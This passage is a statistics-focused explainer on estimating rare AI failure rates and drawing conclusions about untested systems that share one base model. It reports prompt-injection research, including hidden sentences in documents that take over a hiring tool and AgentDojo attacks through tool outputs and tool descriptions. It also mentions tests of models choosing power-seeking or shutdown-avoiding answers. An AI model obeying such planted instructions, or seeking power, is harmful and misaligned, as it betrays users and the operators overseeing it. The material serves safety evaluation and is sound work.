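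Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The method's forecasts are usually informative but occasionally useless, and a tester can't tell in advance which kind they have.

Underestimates matter most for safety because they can lead a developer to release a model that fails more often than expected. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. That is still too often for investigators to treat the forecasts as upper limits.

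Small risks add up across queries, so the worst query isn't the only concern. If a system receives 100,000 queries and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a dangerous answer.

They also varied the standing instructions instead of the users' queries, which is closer to what companies do when they build different products on one model. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions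 in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the good one. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in real tasks.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt or customers who find new uses. The experiments extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and a few unusual queries among the top ten can change the fitted line substantially. A query that never produces the behaviour in the sampled answers has no usable score. In one experiment, when fewer than ten queries for a substance had produced a hit after 100 answers each, the researchers had to sample 500 answers per query instead.

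### Sampling from an altered model

Measuring very small probabilities directly takes a lot of computation, and in 2026 researchers published several methods that need less. These methods differ in the kind of access to the model they require and in whether they cover one fixed input or a range of inputs.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to one request. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and sample answers from that version. The estimate then corrects for the change:

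estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version would write it. An answer that the unsafe version writes 1,000 times as often as the original counts for a thousandth. This technique, *importance sampling*, matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

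This method requires the model's weights, so most outside investigators can't use it. It also works badly if the unsafe version rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the original does. On one programming task, Reichherzer and colleagues found that an estimate based on a similar correction was about 1/75 of the true rate, because the altered model's failures didn't include the programs that failed in the original.

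### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

A one-in-100,000 event is hard to observe, but testers can sometimes break it into five stages that each have a one-in-ten chance. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) for answers that run far too long or repeat themselves. To study length, for example, they send a model random prompts and keep those with the longest answers. They then make small changes to those prompts, discard any new version whose answer is too short to have passed the first stage, and again keep those with the longest answers. Multiplying together the share that passes each stage gives the probability of the extreme answer.

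The method needs only prompts and answers, and it worked with as few as 200 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues used it on ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers using a second language model's embeddings. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities don't estimate how often a failure occurs in real use.

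The method also needs a failure that comes in degrees, such as an answer that gets gradually longer. If the hidden sentence either takes over the hiring tool or has no visible effect, testers have no intermediate stages to select on.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found intermediate stages inside the network by looking at how close its internal activity comes to making a particular token the model's top prediction. They estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In that range, methods that search for suitable inputs often found none and so estimated zero.

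This approach requires access to the model's internal activity, and Parulekar and Liu have tried it only on networks of one to four layers. The estimate can be wrong if their assumed distribution of internal activity doesn't match the real one, or if the method counts states that no text could produce. A competing method had a larger overall error but tended to overestimate, and it did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, so an investigator looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

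### Giving more samples to promising answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and pauses its answers partway through. The method groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure, copies those in small groups that seem more likely to fail, and drops some from crowded groups. Each answer has a weight, and the copies share the weight of the group they came from. For example, if two of 100 partial answers seem more likely to fail, they have a combined weight of 0.02. The method might replace them with ten copies that each have a weight of 0.002 and continue differently. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that failed.

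The estimate is correct on average however the testers group the answers, but a single run can be far off. On a small story-writing model, where the true probability of a toxic story was about 1.2 in 100,000, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Grouping by the judge's score for each unfinished story was less efficient than ordinary sampling. The best version grouped stories by the model's internal activity at first and by the judge's score later. It was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and it requires access to the model's internals.

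The version that uses only the judge's score did better on larger models. It doesn't need access to the weights, but testers must be able to stop an answer and resume it from the same point, which a commercial product may not allow.

The method also helps if investigators later decide their definition of failure was too narrow. They can reuse the answers they already have, because those answers came from the original model. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, the estimates that used internal activity were still within about 2% of the reference value, while two methods that had concentrated on the original definition were off by around 60%.

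### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, is for failures that fine-tuning has made rare. It compares the probabilities that the base model and the fine-tuned model give to each next token, then exaggerates the difference in the opposite direction:

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_tuned) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the base model. Positive values extrapolate past the base model, away from the fine-tuned model, and should make the suppressed failure more common. In the password example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed when α was 4.5.

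The researchers then estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate by assuming that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly with α. They calculate the slope from how quickly the probability of each failing answer changes, so they need to label answers at only one value of α. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. ALE could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled answers and a larger unlabelled set, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of labelled answers.

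The errors were larger on some longer programming tasks, where one estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. The straight line bends once most answers fail, so estimates that start too close to that point tend to be too high. All the evidence comes from versions of one model writing short pieces of code.

ALE needs the full token probabilities of both models, which must share a tokenizer. A developer has these probabilities, as does anyone with the weights of both models. ALE also works only if fine-tuning changed the failure rate. If the hiring tool inherited its weakness to hidden sentences from the base model and fine-tuning did not change it, exaggerating the difference between the two models would not make the failure more common.

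## From the tested systems to the untested ones

The limits on the hiring tool's failure rate apply only to the hiring tool. Investigators can draw conclusions about the 30 untested systems only if something connects those systems to the ten that passed. The connection can be random selection, because ten systems drawn by lot tend to resemble the 40 they came from. It can also be a shared component, if any defect would have to come from that component. These two kinds of connection can lead to very different conclusions.

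### Ten systems drawn by lot

Suppose the investigators draw ten of the 40 systems at random, the test never misses a defect, and all ten pass. (In the example they chose the ten by risk, so this calculation wouldn't strictly apply.) If d of the 40 systems are defective, the first system drawn is sound with probability (40 − d)/40. If it is, the second is sound with probability (39 − d)/39, and so on. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives:

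P(no defect found) = C(40 − d, 10) / C(40, 10)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the hypergeometric probability, which suits small groups because each system can be drawn only once.

| Defective systems among the 40 | Probability that all ten tests are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.217 |
| 8 | 0.076 |
| 9 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.035 |

As with the 3/n bound, investigators can exclude a given number of defective systems if, with that many, the tests would come back clean at most 5% of the time. They can exclude ten but not nine, so up to nine of the 30 untested systems (30%) could have the defect.

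Lowering the limit takes a lot of testing. The investigators would need 18 clean systems to exclude five defective ones, and 38 to exclude a single one. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* states that absolute proof that an animal population is free of an infection would require a perfect test of every individual.

Tests that miss some defects make the limit worse. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that allows for this. If the test never raises a false alarm and has sensitivity Se, the probability of a clean result is:

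Σ [C(d, y) × C(40 − d, 10 − y) / C(40, 10)] × (1 − Se)^y

The sum runs over y, the number of defective systems in the sample, and the last factor is the chance that the test misses all of them. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the investigators could exclude 20 defective systems (probability 0.049) but not 19 (0.059), so almost half of the family could be defective even after ten clean tests.

With a perfect test, this calculation needs no assumption about where defects come from. The probabilities come from the draw, so they hold however much the 40 systems have in common. But the calculation also leaves out the most useful thing the investigators know, which is that all 40 run on one base model.

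### One cause for all 40

Suppose the investigators are worried about a defect in the base model. Either all 40 systems have it or none does. Before testing, the investigators give the defect a probability of 0.2. If it is there, a test of one system reveals it with probability 0.5. The tests produce no false alarms.

If the ten tests miss the defect independently of each other, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. After ten clean tests, the probability that the base model is defective is:

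(0.2 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.0002

This applies to the untested systems as much as to the tested ones, so it is far more reassuring than the limit of nine. But it covers only defects in the base model, so a faulty document reader in a few of the 30 could still have gone undetected.

Wildlife researchers use a similar structure for herds. *How sure are you*, a paper on respiratory disease in bighorn sheep, assigns one probability to the pathogen being in the herd and another to a test detecting it in an infected animal.

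The weak point is the assumption that the tests miss independently. If the hidden sentence works only in Portuguese, tests in English will miss the defect in all ten systems. The ten tests then count as one:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

In practice, investigators won't know whether their tests share a blind spot. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the tests all succeed or all miss together, and a 90% chance that they miss independently. If the base model is defective, the probability of ten misses is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.051. The probability of a defect given ten misses is 0.0126, about 50 times what it would be if the tests were certain to be independent. Testing all 40 systems in the same way would lower it only to 0.0123.

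A different kind of test helps much more. If the ten tests share a blind spot and the investigators add one test that is equally sensitive but independent of that blind spot, the probability falls from 0.11 to 0.059. A second such test lowers it to 0.030. Two tests in other languages, with other judges and other kinds of document, could therefore lower the probability more than testing 30 further systems the old way.

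Tests written by another company's AI model may not differ enough from the first model's. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (2026) asked language models for numerical guesses to use as starting assumptions in small statistical analyses. On two of the tasks, guesses from two vendors' models correlated at 0.985 and 0.991, about as closely as repeated guesses from one model. Rewording the question didn't produce independent errors either. The guesses weren't safety tests, but the result is a good reason to check that a second model's tests differ from the first's.

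### The threshold for acting

Suppose the investigators act whenever the probability of a shared defect is above 0.05. If the tests are independent, the probability is 0.0002 and they leave the 30 systems alone, but if the tests share a blind spot, it is 0.11 and they act. The test reports would be identical in both cases, showing ten systems tested and no failures.

A threshold like this should come from the costs. If checking the other 30 systems costs $50,000 and an undiscovered defect would do $1 million of damage, checking is worthwhile when:

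probability × $1,000,000 > $50,000

That gives a threshold of 0.05, assuming the check would find the defect and prevent all the damage. (The 5% used earlier to exclude nine or ten defective systems is a statistical convention, unrelated to these costs.) At a probability of 0.11 the expected damage is about $111,000, and at 0.0002 it is about $240.

Different actions have different thresholds. Asking the 30 operators to report odd behaviour might cost $1,000 in total, and if it prevented the same damage, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.001. Investigators who have a 10% doubt about independence, and so put the probability at 0.013, should send that request but shouldn't pay for the full check. Withdrawing all 40 systems would be justified only at a much higher probability.

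Results near a threshold need care. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a rule that treats a model as worrying if it answers more than 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly. It notes that a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than one of 25.1%, and recommends taking the score's uncertainty into account when making decisions. In the example, the investigators' probability depends mostly on how much they doubt that the tests are independent. It stays above 0.05 if they put the chance of a shared blind spot at 42% or more. Nobody could justify choosing 42% over 35%, so it would be sensible to run one more test of a different kind before deciding.

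### How many tests ten tests are worth

There is a standard shortcut for adjusting a sample whose results tend to agree. Suppose n results each have variance v and any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent results would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten tests with r = 0.8, this is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. The ten tests are worth little more than one.

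| Correlation r | 10 systems | 40 systems | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, so testing more systems soon stops helping.

The formula describes the precision of an average and is only a rough guide to the probability that every test misses. The shortcut of putting 1.2 tests into the common-cause calculation gives a probability of 0.097 for the defect. The direct calculation, with an 80% chance that the tests share a blind spot, gives a similar 0.091. With r = 0.1, however, the shortcut gives 0.006, about half the 0.013 from the direct calculation. When the stakes are high, investigators should write out how the tests could fail together and calculate from that.

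The r in the formula is the correlation between test outcomes across systems. It reflects how much more likely the test is to miss the defect in one system if the defect is present and the test has missed it in another. This is easily confused with other correlations, such as the 0.984 that Chang and colleagues measured between models from one pretraining run, which concerns failure rates across prompts.

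A test can catch the defect in two systems even if their failure rates don't rise and fall together from sentence to sentence. Suppose many hidden sentences work on the hiring tool and many work on the meeting summariser, but none works on both. A test with thousands of sentences would still catch the defect in both. A short test could also catch one system and miss the other even if their failure rates correlate at nearly 1. This could happen if the two systems respond almost identically to every document, but one fails slightly more often on the hardest ones.

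Another result from the same experiment is closer to the correlation used in the formula. Data recipe and pretraining run together accounted for 81% of the variation in models' average failure rates. Two models from one pretraining run share both, so their average failure rates should correlate at about 0.81 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.89). But this correlation is between rates of jailbreaking, and the investigators need one between verdicts on a particular defect.

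They could measure it more directly by planting known defects in a copy of the base model, building ten varied systems on that copy, and running their usual test on each. This would show whether the test tends to miss a defect in one system at a time or in all ten together. They would have to repeat this with a range of defects, and the planted ones may be easier to find than real ones.

### Estimating the family and its systems together

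So far every system has either had the defect or not. Often investigators want to estimate how frequently each system fails, and the systems differ. They could treat each system separately, which wastes what the others show about it. They could also combine all the trials as if they came from one system, which hides the differences. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise between the two. ("Model" here is the statistician's word for a set of equations, so the rest of this section says "hierarchical analysis".)

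If system j fails with probability pⱼ, a simple version is:

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = μ + bⱼ, with bⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ

The logarithm, called the *logit*, converts a probability into a number that can take any value. The family's average is μ, and bⱼ is system j's difference from that average. The spread τ measures how much the systems differ from one another. The analysis estimates μ, τ and all the bⱼ values together.

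The estimate for each tested system then moves towards the family average, an effect called *shrinkage*. If a system's own result has standard error s, the weight on that result is roughly:

τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose the family fails in 4% of trials on average, and one system failed in 10% of its trials with a standard error of 3 percentage points. For simplicity, the spread here is also in percentage points. If the spread is also 3 points, the weight is one half and the estimate for that system is 7%. If the systems are very alike, with a spread of 1 point, the estimate is 4.6%, because most of the excess is probably luck.

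An untested system has no result of its own, so its estimate is simply the family average. With M tested systems, the variance of that prediction is about:

τ² + (τ² + s²) / M

More trials on the ten tested systems reduce s, and testing more systems reduces the second term, but neither reduces the first. Even with unlimited trials on ten systems, the standard deviation of the prediction for an eleventh would be slightly more than τ. If the systems in a family differ a lot, tests of some can't show precisely how another behaves.

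*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* derives a related limit for averages. When researchers average estimates from M AI models, the variance of the average can't fall below the variance between models divided by M, however many times they question each model. If all the models share an error, averaging doesn't reduce it.

### Hierarchical analysis in AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, a free software package for analyses of this kind, in 2025. For their first example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model answered about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mainly because there were five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated overall performance at about 65%, midway between the two areas, with a wide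 interval. An investigator who ran 3,000 trials on the hiring tool and 300 on each of nine others would have the same problem, and by pooling the trials could mistake the hiring tool's failure rate for the family's.

Another of their examples used GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI agents. A model usually either passed or failed every attempt at a given task. An analysis that gave each task its own success rate fitted the results better than one that assumed the same rate for every task. This is another reason to prefer testing on varied tasks to repeating the same ones.

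Researchers have since applied the approach more widely, though mostly to abilities rather than defects. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates and could show differences between AI models that weren't real. On the agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as estimates from the next most careful method. According to the paper, such analyses remain rare in AI evaluation.

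*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used hierarchical estimates to check whether ending an evaluation early would change its conclusions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) instead resampled test scenarios first and then individual runs, because treating every run as independent greatly understates the uncertainty.

The results depend on describing the structure correctly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that a combined analysis of six AI models could change which rankings a reader should believe, but its first attempt had the structure wrong.

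*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these analyses, shows most clearly how uncertain an estimate becomes when part of the sample is small. It covers 29,923 test runs of 54 AI models (counting different reasoning settings as separate models) on nine benchmarks. The models worked through only 13 *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. The estimated standard deviation was almost the same for models and scaffolds, at 0.78 and 0.79 on the logit scale, but the 95% interval was 0.52 to 1.07 for models and 0.06 to 1.74 for scaffolds. For a system that normally succeeds half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise success to 51% at the low end of the scaffold interval and to 85% at the high end.

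Almost 30,000 runs weren't enough to settle the matter, because they used only 13 scaffolds, 11 of which appeared on just one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on one web-browsing benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, already had a reliability of 0.935 or above. Testers can therefore know a lot about the systems they tested but very little about the same model in other software, and the investigators face this problem with the other 30 systems.

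Predicting the behaviour of an untested model in a family is still largely a plan. Luettgau and colleagues mention using one AI model's results to predict those of another in the same family, but only as future work.

### Few systems and an influential prior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, the probability assigned to each possible value before the test. In the HiBayES comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the prior for the spread between models placed most of the probability on values below 0.2 on the logit scale, or about 5 percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time. Each model answered thousands of questions, so the data could easily outweigh this prior in the estimates for those two. But a prediction for a third model would depend heavily on the prior, because two models provide very little evidence about how much models differ.

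*Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012) cites advice from Andrew Gelman that a flat prior on the spread, which treats all values up to some high limit as equally likely, is suitable with at least five groups. With fewer than three groups, this prior may give no usable answer. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) recommends using earlier research to set the prior when there are few groups, and warns against extremely vague priors.

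Ten systems satisfy Gelman's rule, but a clean result creates a further difficulty. If no system fails, the investigators see no differences between systems, so they learn little about the spread. The following example shows how much that can matter. The test is perfect, and the investigators give each system a 0.2 probability of having the defect. They express their prior as imaginary earlier tests, with a defective systems and b sound ones. After ten clean tests, the probability that an untested system is defective is:

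a / (a + b + 10)

| Imaginary defective and sound systems | Correlation between systems in having the defect | Probability for an untested system after ten clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 20 and 80 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

All three priors start at 0.2 and are updated on the same ten results, but the final estimates differ by up to a factor of ten. The difference comes entirely from how alike the investigators assumed the systems to be. The results are weak evidence of how alike the systems are, since ten clean tests are only about 4.5 times as likely under the first prior as under the last. Earlier families in which somebody tested every system would provide better evidence.

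The table also shows why similarity between systems can help or hurt. A clean test of one system is good evidence about the others if the systems tend to either all have the defect or all lack it, but further clean tests add little if they tend to miss the same things. A shared base model tends to produce both effects, so knowing that the systems are very similar isn't enough to decide how much evidence ten clean results provide.

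Relying on a prior can be reasonable. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), the best of four analyses of a language model's quality used what the model's operators already knew. But a simpler analysis sometimes predicted the available feedback better while giving the wrong answer about overall quality. An analysis can therefore fit the tested systems well and still be wrong about the untested ones.

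Investigators who can't defend a single prior can try a range. Suppose they can say only that the probability of a defect in the base model was between 0.1 and 0.4 before testing. With the same sensitivity of 0.5, the probabilities after a clean result are:

| Independent tests the result is worth | Prior of 0.1 | Prior of 0.2 | Prior of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.077 |
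| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |

Under the 0.05 rule, they should act if the tests count as one test and should not act if the tests count as ten, whichever prior they choose. The choice of prior changes the decision only in the middle row.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method used to assess nuclear and other safety-critical software, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the most pessimistic answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an exact solution for the probability that software will handle its next m tasks without failing.

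Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the hiring tool fails on at most one document in 10,000 and specifies nothing else about the failure rate. After 3,000 clean documents, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives a worst-case probability of about 0.895 that the next 1,000 will be clean too. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% of belief on a failure rate of about four in 10,000. A much higher rate would be more dangerous, but 3,000 documents would probably have exposed it, and a much lower rate would be less likely to cause a failure in the next 1,000. Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior changes with the question, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be for another.

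Their method assumes that successive results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, included doubt about this assumption in the prior and found that a growing run of clean tests can eventually make an assessor less confident. For example, suppose a good system fails independently once in 10,000 tasks on average, while a bad one has a 10% chance of failing every task and a 90% chance of failing none. The good system has a 0.7% chance of completing 50,000 tasks without a failure, compared with 90% for the bad one. A long clean run can therefore be stronger evidence that the results are correlated than that the system is reliable. Salako and Zhao conclude that assessors need enough confidence in a system before testing begins, or even favourable results will eventually count against it.

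## What changes when systems are chosen by risk

The investigators in the example picked ten of the family's 40 systems because those ten could do the most harm. If three of the ten have the defect, the rate among the high-risk systems is 30%. The investigators can't conclude from this that 30% of the whole family, or 12 systems, has the defect. The limits for randomly chosen systems don't apply either, because these ten were chosen by risk.

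### Why a targeted sample misleads

*Selection bias* is the error that arises when the way investigators choose cases is related to what they are measuring. Penn State's statistics lesson *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the example of a survey of job openings in a city. Large firms have more openings, so if they are more likely to be in the sample, the average number of openings per firm comes out too high.

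European food inspectors choose their samples in several ways, and comparing the results gives an idea of how large the effect can be. One programme samples widely eaten foods to represent the market. In 2024, 1.2% of its 9,842 samples broke the legal limits on pesticide residues, according to *Pesticide residues in food*, a summary by the EU's food safety authority (EFSA). The rate was 1.8% in national programmes, which take account of past violations and patterns of pesticide use. In border checks on particular foods from particular countries, it was 3.6%, three times the representative rate. For the previous year, *The 2023 European Union report on pesticide residues in food* (Carrasco Cabrera, Di Piazza and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.0% for the representative programme and 2.0% for risk-based sampling. The programmes cover different foods, so risk-based selection may not explain the whole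 gap.

These inspectors look for food that is likely to break the rules, so the violation rates in their targeted samples are higher than the rate in the market as a whole. The investigators instead picked systems that would do a lot of damage if they failed, so it isn't obvious whether their 30% is too high or too low for the family.

### When harm and likelihood give opposite orders

Here are hypothetical figures for three of the 40 systems, with expected harm as probability times damage:

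| System | Damage if defective | Probability of a defect | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | $1,000,000 | 2% | $20,000 |
| Customer service chatbot | $50,000 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Shoe recommender | $2,000 | 30% | $600 |

Ranking the three systems by expected harm reverses their ranking by probability of having the defect. Testing the hiring tool first makes sense for preventing damage, but it is the worst of the three choices for finding out whether the defect exists anywhere in the family, because even a perfect test would find it only 2% of the time.

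Aviation rules are meant to produce this kind of reversal. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on the safety of airplane systems, sets lower acceptable probabilities for failures with worse effects. A minor failure is allowed about once in 1,000 flight hours, a major one about once in 100,000, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Failures with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, have no limit. Under the guidance, developers of complex systems should also work more rigorously where a malfunction would be more severe. Anyone who tested only the flight controls and applied their failure rate to the whole airplane would greatly underestimate how often its systems fail.

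If makers take extra care with high-risk AI systems, finding the defect in three of the ten would suggest that more than nine of the other 30 have it. It would suggest fewer than nine if the high-risk systems are more prone to the defect because they do harder work.

### The worst-case argument

Investigators sometimes test the system they expect to be worst and argue that if it passes, the rest would pass too. For a clean test of the hiring tool to clear the other 39 systems, all of the following must be true:

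- The ranking tracks the defect, so that systems near the top are more prone to it than systems lower down.
- The hiring tool really is at the top of that ranking.
- If the top system passes, every other system would pass.

A ranking by harm can fail to reflect which systems have the defect, as the three systems in the table show. A ranking by likelihood of having the defect would be better, but the investigators would need to know enough about all 40 systems to be sure which should come first. It might be one they know little about, such as a meeting summariser with an unusual document reader.

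Inferring from one system's pass that the others are free of the defect is the easiest step to get wrong. Suppose the hiring tool has a 30% chance of the defect and each of the other 39 systems has a 10% chance, all independently. The hiring tool is the most likely to have the defect, but its pass is no evidence about the others, and the chance that at least one of them is defective is still about 98%. The inference requires a stronger assumption, that any defect in another system also exists in the hiring tool and shows up there at least as easily. Even then, the test can't support a lower limit on the others' failure rates than on the hiring tool's. If 3,000 trials without a failure put the hiring tool's rate below 0.1%, the limit for the others is also 0.1%.

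### Choosing the worst car

American emissions law relies on a worst-case argument of this kind. After sorting its vehicles into test groups, a manufacturer must choose from each group the configuration "expected to be worst-case for exhaust emission compliance" (eCFR, *Emission data vehicle selection*, 40 CFR 86.1828-01). The choice must account for every regulated pollutant, every exhaust test and the effect of air conditioning.

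The word "expected" matters because the manufacturer hasn't measured the other configurations. It must use good engineering judgment, which for some emissions the rule bases on physical properties of the hardware. For fuel vapour, the manufacturer must fit the test vehicle with the worst available hardware, considering the size and material of the fuel tank and of the canister that traps the vapour. An engineer can predict, without testing every car, that a smaller canister will trap less vapour, other things being equal.

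The rule allows for the worst vehicle to differ by pollutant. For cold-weather tests under the older Tier 3 standards, the manufacturer picks the vehicle it expects to emit the most carbon monoxide and the one it expects to emit the most hydrocarbons. If they differ, it must test both. Similarly, investigators who worry about both hidden sentences and dangerous requests in Welsh should look for the worst case for each separately.

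Regulators also arranged to check the predictions. When the EPA (1999) revised its certification programme, it had manufacturers test samples of in-use vehicles at about one and four years old, partly to improve the process that predicts compliance. AI investigators could similarly test a few systems ranked as low-risk to see whether they do better than those ranked as high-risk.

### Does AI have a worst case that testers can recognise?

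A few rankings of AI systems by risk have a similar basis. For example, a system that never reads outside documents can't pick up a hidden sentence from one. But for systems that do read outside text, the evidence suggests that the worst case is hard to recognise in advance.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools. They used four sets of tasks, covering banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, which gave 52 combinations of model and task set. They placed the same malicious instruction, byte for byte, either in the text that a tool returned, where benchmarks usually put it, or in the description that tells the model what the tool does.

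| | Attack succeeds through tool output | Attack succeeds through tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Average of all 52 combinations | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Taking the worse channel for each of the 52 combinations gives an average success rate of 46.5%, compared with 37.5% for the usual channel. The usual test was roughly adequate for most models but greatly understated the risk of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. Without those two, the average increase falls from 9.1 percentage points to 2.1. The median model's risk was only 1.4 points higher than the usual test showed.

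GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through tool outputs, which by the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.7% on the attack success rate. When the same instruction was placed in tool descriptions, it succeeded in 18% to 41% of attempts, depending on the task set. Only two of the 13 models had an average attack success rate below 10% through tool outputs, the usual channel, and both had rates well above 10% through tool descriptions.

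The rankings changed even more than the averages. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) switched order when the instruction moved from one channel to the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so knowing which model was safer on one channel was almost no help in predicting which was safer on the other.

These comparisons are between different models, while the 40 systems all share one model. The detailed results are closer to the investigators' problem because they also show which kind of task was most vulnerable for each model. When the attack came through tool outputs, the Slack tasks were the most vulnerable for ten of the 13 models. When it came through tool descriptions, the Slack tasks were the most vulnerable for only five models, and the travel tasks were for six. A ranking by harm would probably have put banking first, but banking was the most vulnerable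 for one model when the attack came through tool outputs and for two when it came through tool descriptions. The exact counts are unreliable because the attackers' goals differed between task sets and some of the rates come from only 25 attacks.

A model's weaker channel tended to stay the same across kinds of task. When Sakib and colleagues used three task sets to predict the weaker channel on the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time (95% interval 59.6% to 92.3%). Results from other companies' models did not help predict it. Testing five pairs of tasks on both channels recovered about 73% of the extra risk that testing only tool outputs would miss.

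That suggests the investigators would be more likely to find the worst of the 40 systems if they first found out which channel the base model handles badly, then tested the systems that expose that channel to text from strangers, whatever their risk rank. If the ten high-risk systems use only tools that their operators wrote, but some of the other 30 load tools from outside suppliers, ten clean tests could miss the family's main weakness. Sakib and colleagues tried only two channels and mainly one attack wording, so other channels may matter too.

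### Safeguards that hide the defect

High-risk systems may also pass because they are better protected. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems filter inputs and outputs with separate guard models, so a test of the whole product measures the main model and its guards together.

Suppose the base model obeys a hidden sentence in 1% of trials, and the hiring tool's filter blocks 99% of those failures. The hiring tool then fails in one trial in 10,000, and a test of 3,000 documents has only a 26% chance of showing a failure. A meeting summariser built on the same model with no filter fails in one trial in 100. The hiring tool will probably pass, and its users are fairly safe, but that pass would be very poor evidence about the summariser.

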